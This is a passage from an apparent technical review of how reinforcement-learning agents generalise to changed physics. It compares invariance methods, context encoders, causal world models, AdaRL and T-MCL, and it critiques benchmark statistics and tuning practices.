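Chen and colleagues don't need Z because they make two assumptions. Every spurious feature's relation to the label must vary across the training environments, and the same feature must be the stronger one in all of them. The second assumption rules out their own example, where the spurious feature is stronger in A and weaker in B.

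Their method, GALA, works on graphs such as molecules. It splits the training graphs into two groups by whether an ordinary model classifies them correctly. It then looks for the part that graphs with the same label have most in common across the two groups. In a test on artificial graphs, where the stable part matched the label 70 per cent of the time and the spurious part 90 per cent, GALA scored 72.5 per cent, ERM 42.7 and EIIL 39.7. When the stable part matched 80 per cent of the time and the spurious part 60 per cent, GALA still did best, with 84.3 per cent to ERM's 77.3.

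Chen and colleagues write that their assumptions also resolve the counterexample of Lin and colleagues, but the assumptions alone can't. The two versions of the coloured digits have the same pooled data, and in both, colour is the stronger feature in every training environment. The theorem behind GALA also requires that the spurious parts of the two groups share no information once the label is known. Confirming this from pooled data takes some other knowledge of which parts are spurious.

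Huang and colleagues reduce the dependence on the reference model by inferring the environments and training the invariant model together. Their network has several output layers, called heads, one for each supposed environment, and it assigns each example to the head that predicts it best. Another loss term keeps the environments independent of the label. Without that term, the network sorted the examples by label, and its accuracy on census data with a reversed correlation fell from 77.5 to 41.3 per cent. For images of waterbirds on land, the full method scored 78.6 per cent, ten points higher than EIIL did when they ran it. The method still assumes a particular causal structure, which Huang and colleagues acknowledge real data may not follow.

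### What a trajectory adds

An agent's data come in trajectories, and the physics usually stay the same from one step to the next. This can remove the ambiguity in the example with two features. Suppose each trajectory contains 100 steps from a single environment, with independent errors. The stable feature is then wrong about 20 times in every trajectory, give or take 4, while the spurious feature is wrong about 10 times in some trajectories and about 30 times in others. If the features swapped roles, their error patterns would swap too. The environments don't need labels, but the data must record where each trajectory begins and ends. If each trajectory had only one step, the ambiguity would return.

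Trajectories also make the dynamics easier to recognise. For the noisy motor, a single push of 0.5 indicated the wrong sign 16 per cent of the time, but combining ten such pushes reduces this to less than 0.1 per cent.

Seo, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Trajectory-wise Multiple Choice Learning for Dynamics Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, built a method on this idea, known as T-MCL. Its dynamics model has a shared body and three heads. For each training segment, which consists of ten transitions drawn from one trajectory, the method computes the average prediction loss of every head and uses only the smallest:

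L = average over segments of min_h (1/M) Σ −log f_h(s' | s, a, z),

where M is the number of transitions in the segment, f_h is the prediction of head h, and z comes from a context encoder like the one in CaDM. Only the winning head learns from the segment, so it improves on those dynamics and becomes more likely to win similar segments later. All heads first train on all the data for three of the ten rounds, so that each one makes reasonable predictions before they specialise.

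At test time the weights stay fixed. The agent plans its actions using the predictions of the head with the smallest error over the last ten transitions. The planner is given the true reward function, which rules out errors from a learned reward model.

The heads specialised in different dynamics to some extent. In a cartpole task, 95 per cent of the trajectories with a mass of 0.25 went to one head, all those with a mass of 0.5 went to another, and nearly all those with masses of 1.5 and 2.5 went to the third. In a one-legged hopper task, when Seo and colleagues assigned single transitions to heads instead of segments, the transitions for each mass were split among the heads in roughly the same proportions, so no head specialised.

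The tests used parameters outside the training range, with three runs per method. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, training used masses between 0.25 and 2.5 times a base value, and the test used 0.1, 0.15, 2.75 and 3.0 times that value. T-MCL's average return was 19,280, compared with 2,224 for PETS, which plans with an ensemble of ordinary models. On a four-legged robot, training disabled one of three legs and the test disabled the fourth. T-MCL's return in that test was 3.5 times CaDM's.

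Giving PETS several heads without the new loss did not help on HalfCheetah. Averaging the predictions of the trained heads instead of choosing one lowered the return, and so did removing z. Performance also fell with more than three heads, because trajectories with similar dynamics were then split among several heads and each had less data to learn from.

### Grouping estimates by their effects

*A Relational Intervention Approach for Unsupervised Dynamics Generalization in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Guo, Gong and Tao, 2022) keeps a single prediction model and groups the estimates z instead. Guo, Gong and Tao argue that an encoder trained only to predict the next state also stores details of the recent states and actions, so its z differs even when the physics is the same.

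The first remedy is a small network trained to predict whether two estimates came from the same trajectory. This makes estimates from one trajectory more alike, but it also pushes apart estimates from different trajectories of the same robot. It can also favour a z that stores anything that lasts through an episode, such as a pattern in the policy's actions.

They therefore add a comparison of effects. Given estimates z_j and z_k, the method keeps the state and action the same, predicts the next state with each estimate, and measures the difference. It averages this difference over a batch of recorded states and actions to get a distance d, and converts it into a similarity

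w = exp(−d/β),

where β sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. A pair from different trajectories then counts as the same environment with weight w and as different environments with weight 1 − w. For the motor, two estimates that both indicate a positive sign give the same predictions, so w is 1 even if they came from different episodes. Opposite signs give predictions that differ by twice the size of the push.

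Guo and colleagues call this an intervention because it changes z while holding everything else constant. But the change happens in the learned model, not in the real system. If z has no effect in the model when it should, every pair looks similar.

They tested the method on parameters outside the training range, running their own method ten times and the others three times. The average returns were:

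| Task | CaDM | T-MCL | Relational intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −714 | −691 | −588 |
| Ant | 1,660 | 2,995 | 3,298 |
| Hopper | 845 | 999 | 1,057 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,877 | 9,040 | 10,859 |
| HalfCheetah, disabled joint | 3,656 | 3,999 | 4,819 |
| Slim humanoid | 859 | 2,099 | 2,433 |

The gains over T-MCL range from 6 to 21 per cent. Some are uncertain because T-MCL's three runs varied widely. With a disabled joint, for example, the gain is only about 1.6 times its standard error. T-MCL's return on HalfCheetah is less than half of what Seo and colleagues reported, but the two studies varied different parameters over different ranges, so their returns aren't comparable. The new method did about as well without the true environment labels as with them.

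It is less clear that better grouping caused the gains. Guo and colleagues clustered the estimates and compared the clusters with the true environments, using a score that is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for chance. On the pendulum, their method scored 0.94, while it scored 0.76 without the comparison of effects and CaDM scored 0.52. Their method scored only 0.31 on HalfCheetah and 0.04 on the slim humanoid, yet its return on the humanoid was 16 per cent higher than T-MCL's. The extra training signal may have improved the humanoid model in some way that had little to do with separating the environments.

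Both methods suit a limited number of distinct dynamics, such as those of a robot with one of several legs disabled. When gravity or mass varies continuously, every episode may have its own value, so there are no natural groups to find. The encoders in DALI (2025) and DMA*-SH (2026) infer z from a single episode, so these methods don't need to group episodes.

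## Should an agent adapt to its environment or ignore the differences?

A context encoder and an invariance penalty can conflict. The encoder is useful because its output z differs between environments with different dynamics. The adversarial classifier that Zhang and colleagues used for block MDPs trains the representation to contain no information about which environment it came from. Adding the two losses together therefore trains the network to both keep and discard the same information.

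The conflict is sharpest when each environment has its own fixed context. If the environment label E determines the context c, then

I(z; c) ≤ I(z; E),

where I is mutual information. The classifier pushes the right-hand side towards zero, so z loses its information about the context too.

### A colour and a motor sign

Suppose a robot trains in two halls. The motor works normally in the blue hall and in reverse in the green one. As in the earlier motor example, the robot starts at 1, moves to s + c·a and pays the square of its new position. Before this move it may make one free test push of 0.5. Noise makes the push indicate the wrong sign 16 per cent of the time. The table gives the average cost of the scored move, leaving out noise in that move:

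| What the agent uses | Colours as in training | Colours swapped | New colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing that identifies the hall | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Colour | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Test push | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

The colour and the test push both identify the hall, so a strict penalty removes both. The best remaining policy is to do nothing, at a cost of 1. An encoder trained only to predict relies on colour, because colour is never wrong in training and the push sometimes is. If the colours are then swapped, the agent drives to 2 and incurs a cost of 4. In a red hall, an encoder that outputs one of the two signs at random leads to an average cost of 2, which is worse than standing still. Only the push remains useful everywhere, and more pushes would bring the cost of relying on it close to zero.

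The penalty does this damage only because each hall has one kind of motor. If both kinds were equally common in both halls, the label would carry no information about the sign, and the classifier would remove the colour but keep the sign.

Choosing causal features doesn't resolve the conflict by itself. Da Costa Cunha and colleagues write that a policy based only on causal predictors is "inherently robust to distribution shifts". For the motor, this is true only if the sign is one of the causal predictors and the agent can determine it.

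### What has to stay the same

A better requirement is that the transition rule be stable once the agent knows z:

P(s' | s, a, z, E) = P(s' | s, a, z).

If z is the motor's sign, s' = s + z·a holds in both halls, so the requirement is met. If z is empty, the same push has opposite effects in the two halls, so the requirement is not met.

In the two training halls, a z that records only the colour also passes. It would fail if we added a third hall, green with a normal motor, because green would then occur with both effects. But a z that stores the hall's number passes with any number of training halls, since each hall follows a single rule, and it is useless in a new hall. The method therefore also needs to encourage the same z for environments that behave alike. The relational intervention of Guo and colleagues does this by comparing the predictions from different estimates of z.

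This suggests splitting the representation into three parts. The first describes the state in the same terms in every environment, the second holds the few factors that change the dynamics, and the third holds appearance, which the policy doesn't need.

*Invariance Through Inference* (Yoneda, Yang and colleagues, 2021) adapts a robot to new appearances after deployment. It retrains the encoder, without using rewards, until the encoder's outputs have the same distribution as in training. It also uses frozen models of the training dynamics to keep successive outputs consistent with the robot's actions. The method assumes that the dynamics haven't changed. If the motor were reversed, the encoder could match the frozen models by representing every position as its mirror image, and a robot told to go to position 2 would go to −2.

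### AdaRL: a graph of what changes

Huang, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *AdaRL*, built this kind of split into a model of the environment. They object to keeping only what environments share, because the shared part may shrink as environments are added and the varying part can be informative. In their model, each component i of the state follows

s'ᵢ = fᵢ(mᵢ⊙s, nᵢ·a, pᵢ⊙θ, noise).

The masks m, n and p consist of zeros and ones, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, so a zero removes the influence of the corresponding entry. Similar equations give the observation and the reward. The functions and masks are the same in all environments. Only θ, a short vector of change factors, differs between environments, and it stays constant within each one.

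The method chooses the policy's inputs by tracing the graph defined by the masks backwards from the reward. It keeps every state component that can affect a future reward, and every change factor that affects the reward or one of those components. Huang and colleagues prove that this set is sufficient and minimal, provided the graph accounts for exactly the independences in the data. In the two halls, the policy receives the sign because it affects the position, but not the colour, which affects only the image. The model still uses the colour to interpret the image.

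The method has four steps:

1. A random policy collects data in several labelled training environments.
2. A recurrent encoder and the environment model train together to reconstruct observations and rewards and to predict the next ones. Penalties favour masks with few ones, and values of θ that differ little between environments.
3. One policy, which receives the selected state components and change factors, trains in all the environments at once.
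4. In a new environment, the agent collects a small sample and fits θ to it, leaving everything else fixed.

The penalty on differences in θ discourages the model from simply numbering the environments. The paper proves that the data determine the graph if the agent observes the true state. For camera images, it shows only that some changes can be located.

The dynamics tests used cartpole. Gravity took five values from 5 to 40 in training, and 15 or 55 in the test. The cart's mass took five values from 0.5 to 4.5 in training, and 1.0 or 5.5 in the test. The table gives average scores over 30 runs with state readings and 50 samples from the test environment. CAVIA is a meta-learning method, like PEARL. It adapts a small set of context parameters.

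| Test | Pooled training | Better of PEARL and CAVIA | AdaRL without masks | AdaRL | Trained in the test environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity, interpolation | 1,099 | 1,647 | 1,941 | 2,218 | 2,486 |
| Gravity, extrapolation | 205 | 435 | 440 | 508 | 694 |
| Mass, interpolation | 749 | 2,140 | 1,946 | 2,260 | 2,678 |
| Mass, extrapolation | 371 | 973 | 875 | 1,002 | 1,406 |
| Both, interpolation | 365 | 1,261 | 1,157 | 1,428 | 1,984 |
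| Both, extrapolation | 337 | 648 | 596 | 689 | 939 |

In extrapolation, AdaRL scored at least twice as high as pooled training and reached just over 70 per cent of the score of an agent trained in the test environment. Its lead over the better meta-learning method was smaller: 17 per cent when gravity changed, 3 per cent when mass changed and 6 per cent when both did. The masks raised the score by 14 to 23 per cent, which is the clearest evidence that the graph helps. With 10,000 test samples instead of 50, PEARL scored slightly higher than AdaRL on the heavy cart (1,295 to 1,264). Much of AdaRL's advantage is therefore that it needs little data.

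The estimated θ was nearly linear in gravity and monotonic in mass. AdaRL also did well on the video game Pong when the screen was rotated beyond the training angles, scoring 15.8 against 6.4 for pooled training. Rotating the screen is closer to an observation shift, since it doesn't change the game's rules, though Huang and colleagues class it as a change in dynamics.

### Planning with only the shared part

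Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Efficient Causal Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Systematic Generalization*, ask how far an agent can get with the shared part alone. Their workshop version, *Invariance Discovery for Systematic Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, names the idea in its title. They write the dynamics of environment i as

P_i(s' | s, a) = P_G(s' | s, a)·F_i(s' | s, a),

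where P_G is common to an infinite family of environments and F_i is specific to one. The algorithm tests which current features influence which next features in each training environment, and keeps only the links present in all of them. It then estimates P_G from the combined data and plans with it for any given reward, without any experience of the new environment.

The guarantee requires that each feature have few causes, that the training environments together reveal exactly the links common to the whole family, and that their specific factors average out. The agent must also be able to start a transition from any state it chooses. The number of samples then grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. But part of the error remains however much training data the agent has. For a problem with S states, A actions and H steps, the bound on this part is

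2·λ·S·A·H³,

where λ is the largest total difference between the shared model's probabilities and those of any environment. With 10 states, 5 actions and 10 steps, the highest possible return is 10. Keeping the bound below 1 requires λ to be under 0.00001, so the environments would have to be almost identical.

The motor with an unknown sign is at the other extreme. The link from action to position exists in both environments, so the algorithm keeps it. But the sign of the effect differs between them, so the shared model predicts that every push is equally likely to go either way. This gives λ = 1, and an agent that plans with the model again does nothing, even though the two environments share a causal graph.

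Mutti and colleagues say that only experience in the new environment can remove the remaining error. A context encoder and AdaRL's last step both use such experience. Mutti and colleagues tested their algorithm on a small synthetic model of how sleep, study, diet and other habits affect a person's weight and grades. From three simulated people, the algorithm recovered the shared links and came close to the best achievable value for a new person.

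### Does a robust agent need a causal model?

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, assume that an agent already copes with a wide range of changes and work out what it must know. They conclude that it must know a causal model, which consists of a graph with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects, and the probability of each variable given its direct causes.

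The changes they consider are local interventions. Such an intervention alters a variable by a fixed rule that doesn't depend on other variables, such as setting friction to 0.2, adding 1 to a mass or flipping a motor's sign. The theorem has these main assumptions:

- The agent makes one decision, which affects the utility (its score) but none of the environment variables that the utility depends on.
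- No single policy is best for every distribution of the environment's variables.
- The agent knows which intervention has occurred, and has low regret under every local intervention on every variable, including hidden ones, and under every random mixture of them.

If regret is zero, the agent's policies determine the graph and probabilities for all direct and indirect causes of the utility. If regret is at most δ, they determine an approximate model whose errors grow in proportion to δ when δ is small. The theorem holds for all but a negligible set of finely tuned environments. Richens and Everitt prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

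The proof recovers the model from the points at which the agent switches actions. Suppose a robot chooses between a fast gait, which earns 1 on a floor with good grip and 0 on a slippery one, and a careful gait, which always earns 0.5. Wetting the floor makes it slippery with probability 0.8, but an observer doesn't know this number. The observer tells the robot that someone will wet the floor with probability q, and otherwise ensure good grip. The fast gait then earns 1 − 0.8q on average, so the careful gait becomes the better choice when q rises above 0.625. An observer who knows the payoffs and sees the robot switch at that point can calculate 0.5/0.625 = 0.8 without examining the floor.

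Repeating the procedure with a dried floor gives another probability. If it differs from 0.8, wetness affects slipperiness. The full proof starts with the direct causes of the utility and works back to more distant ones. A robot with a regret of up to 0.05 could switch anywhere between about 0.56 and 0.69, so the observer's estimate could fall anywhere between 0.73 and 0.89. With that much error, the observer can miss causes that have weak effects.

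The theorem shows why ignoring all differences isn't enough when the best policy depends on the environment. The agent has to know how each change alters the outcome. A causal model combines adaptation and invariance, because an intervention changes a few of its mechanisms and leaves most of them fixed.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem doesn't show that any training method produces such an agent. Richens and Everitt note that a simple reward signal may not be enough, and that no agent can learn a causal model that its training data don't determine, as with the coin that always sat at the end of the level. "Learned" here means that someone could reconstruct the model from the policy's responses to enough interventions. The theorem doesn't imply that the network contains a component shaped like a graph.

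The first assumption also excludes ordinary control. A robot's action changes its position, which then affects its reward, so the theorem as proved doesn't cover MDPs. Richens and Everitt expect it could be extended, since the assumption mainly simplifies the proofs. The theorem also assumes an agent that can handle a far wider range of changes than any benchmark tests. An agent that copes with new values of gravity and string length may need to know only how those two quantities affect its task.

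The agent is also told what has changed. Richens and Everitt argue that this makes the result stronger, because coping with unknown changes is harder. But if the motor's sign is hidden and the agent has only one move, no agent can have low regret under both signs, so the theorem doesn't apply to that case.

*General agents contain world models* (2025) extends the approach to agents that pursue goals over many steps. It concludes that agents need less causal knowledge to handle new tasks than to handle new environments. It also proves that an optimal agent concerned with only the next step doesn't need to learn the transition probabilities.

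*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires low regret only on average, rather than in every case, and allows stochastic policies. In a fully observed environment whose dynamics don't change, the agent bets on whether an action will lead to a given state more than k times in n attempts. Its bets across all values of k give an estimate of the transition probability. With 100 attempts and an average regret of 2 per cent, the estimate's average error is guaranteed to be at most about 0.2, which is a loose bound for a probability.

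Nayebi's result for partly hidden environments applies directly to the motor. Suppose two long histories end at the same position but indicate opposite signs. A rightward push of 0.5 moves the point right 84 per cent of the time after one history and 16 per cent after the other. An agent whose memory doesn't distinguish the histories must bet the same way after both, so its average regret is at least 40 per cent of the best achievable success rate. An agent with low regret must therefore remember the sign, but it doesn't need to remember the colour, because the colour never changes which bet is best.

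Even perfect bets of this simple kind don't generally reveal the exact probabilities. Nayebi constructs two environments with different probabilities but the same best bets, and shows that comparing each event with lotteries of known odds recovers the probabilities.

### Causal world models under changed dynamics

Several recent systems build causal structure into a learned world model, though few test it under changed dynamics. *Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World* (2025) learns several causal subgraphs. Its evidence concerns how well these graphs match the environment's structure, not returns under new physics. *CausalVAE as a Plug-in for World Models* (2026) adds a module for causal relations to existing world models, and reports that the module improves generalisation and makes counterfactual predictions more consistent.

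*Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) froze trained models and then changed the layout of the room. How well the models generalised depended heavily on the change. Moving a bay to the other side of a corridor hardly alters how an agent moves relative to the walls, so success there is weak evidence of causal understanding. Adding space that the model had never seen was a harder test. However, none of these changes altered the agent's mass or motors.

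Yang (2026), in *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, tested larger physical changes on an agent without a causal graph, a version of DreamerV3 that monitors its own prediction errors. When the errors rise suddenly, the agent discards its stored experience, keeps its learned representation and continues training. After gravity doubled or the motors lost half their strength, it earned 95 to 153 more return over the first 30,000 frames than the comparison methods, across three seeds. In those runs the response began exactly at the change. When the detector triggered the response instead, the gain was similar for gravity. An agent that started a fresh dynamics model after the change eventually did just as well, so keeping the old representation sped up recovery but didn't raise the final score.

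## How large are the gains, and what decides their size?

In the quadrotor test of *GzDRL*, randomised training raised the average reward from 440 to 643, a gain of 203 points, or 46 per cent. The percentage depends on where the reward scale has its zero. If every episode had included a fixed bonus of 1,000, the same two policies would have scored 1,440 and 1,643, a gain of only 14 per cent. The gain in points would still be 203, but we can't tell whether that is a lot without knowing how much a better policy could have scored.

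A more informative measure is the share of the available room that a method fills:

(new score − baseline) / (best achievable score − baseline).

DALI's gain on Ball-in-Cup was 88 per cent in relative terms and 0.17 in absolute terms, but it filled only about a quarter of the room. Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues (2022), in *Contextualize Me*, call the room that a policy π leaves unfilled its optimality gap:

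gap = E[G(c, best policy for c) − G(c, π)],

where G is the return and the average runs over the test contexts c. Since the best return is rarely known, they substitute the return of a specialist, an agent trained on that context alone. If the specialist itself falls short of the best, the gap looks smaller than it is.

One study compared a general cartpole agent, trained on 64 pole lengths without seeing the length, with specialists each trained on one length. The general agent trailed the specialists by at least 30 points in mean, median and IQM. The paper describes this as not a huge decrease, but average return can hide how often a policy fails outright, and the general agent also completed around 40 per cent fewer episodes.

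### Plain algorithms against specialised ones

Packer and colleagues avoided the problem of reward scales by counting successes, such as walking 20 metres or balancing a pole for 195 of 200 steps. They tested two standard algorithms, A2C and PPO, each alone and combined with either RL² or EPOpt. After a warm-up, EPOpt learns only from the worst 10 per cent of its episodes, to improve the policy where it is weakest.

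Each agent was trained on one version of a task (default, varied or extreme physics) and then tested on all three. "Interpolation" below is the success rate when an agent was both trained and tested on varied physics. "Extrapolation" is the geometric mean of three success rates: trained on default and tested on varied physics, trained on default and tested on extreme, and trained on varied and tested on extreme. The figures are percentages, averaged over six tasks and five runs. RL² used a recurrent network, and the others used a network without memory.

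| Algorithm | Default physics | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 78 | 77 | 64 |
| PPO | 78 | 71 | 48 |
| EPOpt with A2C | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| EPOpt with PPO | 85 | 85 | 59 |
| RL² with A2C | 46 | 46 | 34 |
| RL² with PPO | 22 | 30 | 21 |

The overall conclusion that plain algorithms generalised better holds for three of the four specialised combinations. The fourth, EPOpt with PPO, interpolated best of all and extrapolated better than plain PPO, but not better than A2C.

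The results for individual tasks weaken even that success. Nearly all of the 15-point lead of EPOpt with PPO over plain PPO in interpolation came from two tasks, a pendulum and a one-legged hopper. On the pendulum, plain PPO had a success rate of zero with default physics, so it trailed partly because it never learned the task. RL² also struggled to learn, succeeding less than half the time under the physics it trained on, so its results can't show whether inferring the dynamics helps. AMAGO, which also uses a memory and learns from return, later did far better than memoryless randomisation on the Actuator Inversion Benchmark, so RL² probably did poorly because recurrent networks were hard to train in 2018.

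Physics settings far from the training range are also not always harder. In a task where a car has to reach a hilltop, plain A2C scored 84 per cent in interpolation but 90 per cent in extrapolation. Packer and colleagues mapped the rewards and found that much of the extreme range consisted of cars with a strong push, which climb the hill easily.

Difficulty can also change abruptly. Benjamins and colleagues trained an agent on a standard pendulum, then tested it with each parameter set to between 0.1 and 2.2 times its default. The agent coped with every starting angle but did badly under many changes of gravity and length. Lowering the pendulum's speed limit hurt the agent badly below 0.7 times the default, but much less above that. A single extrapolation score averages over these abrupt changes, so scores for each context are more useful. Some of these settings may be impossible for any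 agent, which is another reason to compare with a specialist.

### When does seeing the context help?

The tasks in these experiments come from CARL (Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues, 2021), a library of standard tasks with adjustable physical parameters. The experimenter can show these parameters to the agent or hide them. By the later study, the library offered 145 such parameters, 99 per cent of which affect the dynamics.

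Benjamins and colleagues prove that any two contexts either share a best policy or have a "conflict state", which the agent can reach in both and where the best actions differ. Without a conflict state, showing the agent the context can't raise the best possible return, although it may make learning easier or give the network something to overfit to.

Benjamins and colleagues found both benefit and harm from appending the context to the state. On a two-legged walker in fluid of varying viscosity, agents given the context learned faster, reached higher returns and failed less often in tests. On a pendulum of varying length, average return over 20 seeds did not differ meaningfully, and the agent without the context did far better on part of the test range. In cartpole, the context helped when the pole's length varied together with the time between decisions, but the agent without it did much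 better when length varied together with gravity. The researchers suspect that the effects of length and gravity cancel out, which would leave little to gain from knowing either. Neither kind of agent coped reliably with new combinations of familiar values.

A newer comparison on CARL, from August 2026, found larger differences. *Dynamic Context Scheduling* compared its schedules of changing physics with baselines that kept the context constant within each episode. The table gives IQM returns over familiar and unfamiliar contexts together:

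| Training | Cartpole | Walker | Car racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant context, visible | 429 | 31 | −86 |
| Constant context, hidden | 410 | 92 | 104 |
| Best schedule, visible | 468 | 151 | −35 |
| Best schedule, hidden | 463 | 131 | 592 |

When the context was constant, letting the agent see it helped slightly on cartpole and hurt on the other two tasks. The walker trained on only three contexts, and the researchers think the agent overfitted to their values. The car-racing scores come from five seeds, and the middle half of the runs with a constant hidden context scored between −59 and 379.

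The gain from scheduling depends heavily on when training stops. Halfway through, the walker that saw a constant context scored 78 and the best schedule with a visible context scored 119, a gain of 42. By the end, the gain was 120, and more than half of that increase came from the baseline getting worse. The reported scores are from the end of training because picking each agent's best moment would require knowing its test results in advance. That rule is fair, but an engineer who stopped the baseline earlier would see a much smaller gain.

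### Wider training and weak baselines

The strength of domain randomisation as a baseline depends on the range it covers. In *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*, Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026) trained PPO, SAC (which reuses stored experience) and TD-MPC2 (which plans with a learned model) on 18 simulated control tasks. They used either fixed physics or one of four increasingly wide ranges of physical parameters. The narrowest range scaled masses by 0.85 to 1.15 and the widest by 0.5 to 1.8, and the ranges for other parameters widened similarly.

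One test kept parameters close to their defaults, and another used shifted values, such as masses scaled by 0.70 to 0.85 or by 1.15 to 1.30. Training on the two widest ranges, which contained all the shifted values, didn't consistently beat training on narrower ones. On a task in which a finger spins an object, the narrowest range did well in the shifted test even though it contained none of the shifted values. Hamed and colleagues explain that a wider range also makes the task harder to learn and gives the agent less experience of each part of the range. None of the three algorithms consistently benefited more from randomisation than the others.

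These transfer scores come from the best of several training runs for each setting. Reporting the best run suits an engineer who can train several policies and keep one, but it can make a method with more variable runs look better than another when it is no better on average. If scores are normally distributed, the best of six runs is expected to lie about 1.3 standard deviations above the average.

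*Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026) provides an extreme example of a weak baseline. In it, a general controller learned to make a humanoid follow recorded human movements under varying wind and gravity. A controller trained across the whole range of conditions did worse than one trained without these disturbances, even in tests within that range. Adding an objective that taught the controller to infer the dynamics recovered much of the loss and modestly improved results outside the range. Comparing this controller with only the randomised one would make inference look more valuable than comparing it with both. On the Walker task, by contrast, Benad and colleagues found that plain randomisation was enough and that context, whether given or inferred, could hurt performance.

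The ranking of methods also depends on how the training budget is measured. In the study by Hamed and colleagues, SAC and TD-MPC2 generally needed fewer simulated steps than PPO, but PPO ran 2,048 simulations in parallel and often reached a good policy in less wall-clock time. A method that infers the context may therefore outperform another given the same number of steps but do worse given the same training time.

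### How many training runs are enough?

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a result from a single seed an anecdote. If n runs have a standard deviation of s, the standard error of their average is s/√n. Suppose two methods each have a standard deviation of 0.15 across runs. With ten runs each, the difference between their averages has a standard error of 0.07, so a measured gain of 0.05 could easily be due to chance. Reducing the standard error to 0.025, half the gain, would take 72 runs of each method.

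Averaging over many tasks makes small gains easier to detect. With 14 equally noisy tasks, the number in the Actuator Inversion Benchmark, ten runs per task reduce the standard error to 0.018, so a gain of 0.05 is clearly detectable. But this standard error reflects only random variation between runs, not whether the gain would appear on a fifteenth task. Two tasks can account for nearly all of an average, as the pendulum and hopper do in the study by Packer and colleagues. Test episodes can't replace training runs either. The 1,000 episodes in *GzDRL* measure the difference between the tested policies to within about 9 points, but they don't show how much a newly trained pair would differ.

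Many papers report a bootstrap interval, which is calculated by resampling the existing runs with replacement thousands of times, recalculating the score each time, and taking the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of scores. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) found that these intervals work well for IQMs and medians over many tasks with as few as 10 runs per task, but are too narrow with 3. *Position* (2024), a critique of benchmarking, found that in comparisons between algorithms the intervals failed too often with fewer than 100 runs per algorithm and task, and estimated that reaching 100 would take 20 to 50 times more computing power. By either standard, the three runs behind T-MCL and the five behind IPO's door-opening test are too few to settle a close comparison.

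### Test contexts used for tuning

Every method has settings to choose, and how they are chosen can inflate its score. Zhao and colleagues found that the common practice of choosing algorithms by training return leads to the wrong choice when the physics change. Choosing by test return in effect turns the test contexts into training data. A third set of contexts, used only for tuning, avoids both problems. It should lie outside the training range, as the test contexts do, but not overlap with the test contexts.

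Packer and colleagues searched a total of 183 combinations of settings across all six algorithms for each training environment, and kept the ones with the highest success rate on the same version of the task as in training. The extreme contexts therefore did not influence the choice of settings for agents trained on default or varied physics.

The schedules in the CARL comparison had an advantage, because the researchers picked the best of a large set by its score over all the test contexts. The spread of the cartpole baseline's runs suggests that an average of ten runs is uncertain by about 12 points. With that uncertainty, the top score among 20 equally good schedules would be expected to exceed their true level by about 22 points, more than half of the reported 39-point gain with a visible context, and the researchers searched more than 20. The car-racing result is harder to attribute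 to luck, because the middle half of the best schedule's runs scored between 549 and 626.

A second search in the same paper shows the effect directly. It scored each sequence of schedules with three or four seeds, again on the test contexts. When the researchers retrained the most promising sequences with more seeds, the ranking changed substantially and some fell below the constant-context baseline.

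### Extrapolating from a single context

Randomisation requires data from many contexts. Chapman, Karhadkar and Montúfar (2025), in *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts*, ask how far an agent can get with data from one context, c₀, if it also knows how a small change in the context would change the outcome. Suppose the next state is a fixed function f(s, a, c). Close to c₀, they replace it with a linear approximation,

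f̃(s, a, c) = f(s, a, c₀) + (∂f/∂c)·(c − c₀).

They approximate the reward R in the same way, including the effect of the altered next state s':

R̃ = R + (∂R/∂c)·(c − c₀) + (∂R/∂s')·(∂f/∂c)·(c − c₀).

The Bellman equation defines the Q-function as the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. Their context-enhanced version uses the approximations in place of the true functions:

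Q(s, a, c) = R̃ + γ·E[Q(f̃(s, a, c), a', c)],

where a' is the policy's next action and γ is the discount factor. In practice, the method takes a recorded transition, picks a nearby context at random, shifts the next state and reward by these formulas, and trains on the result as if the agent had experienced it.

For the noise-free motor, f = s + c·a, so ∂f/∂c = a. Suppose the agent has data only from c₀ = +1, including a push of −1 that moved the point from 1 to 0. For a reversed motor (c = −1), the formula gives 0 + (−1)·(−2) = 2, which is exact because the position is linear in c. The reward, −s'², is not linear in c, and its approximation is too high by a²·(c − c₀)². This hardly matters for a slightly weak motor with c = 0.9, where the agent would push by −1.125 when −1.111 is best. For the reversed motor, the excess is 4a², and the approximate reward grows without limit as the agent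 pushes harder.

Chapman and colleagues prove that, for a given policy, the error in Q is at most a constant times the squared distance between the context c and the training context c₀. In a small grid world, the measured error grew roughly as the square of this distance near the training context.

The proof requires the dynamics and reward to have continuous derivatives with respect to c. Swapping two control channels breaks this condition because there are no intermediate steps between the original and swapped arrangements. The agent must also see the context, and someone must supply the derivatives. For deterministic dynamics, the theorem also limits the discount factor γ. If the dynamics don't shrink differences between states, γ must be below 1/(1 + L), where L measures how sharply the policy's action changes with its inputs. For the motor and the rule a = −s, L is 1, so γ must be below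 0.5. Agents for control tasks typically use 0.99 or more, so the guarantee rarely covers them.

The evidence for practical use therefore comes from experiments. Chapman and colleagues compared their method with ordinary training in one context and with local randomisation, which simulates the nearby contexts exactly. They trained 10 policies per method. On a pendulum with varying gravity and target position, both the new method and local randomisation consistently beat ordinary training, and the new method was well ahead of local randomisation for some targets. On two simulated robots, the new method did about as well as local randomisation over most of the range, but ordinary training was best at the highest target speeds. The robot tests changed only the goal, not the physics, so the pendulum is stronger evidence about dynamics. An engineer who can differentiate the equations of motion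 can often simulate the nearby contexts too, and would then gain little from the approximation.

### Is there anything left to infer?

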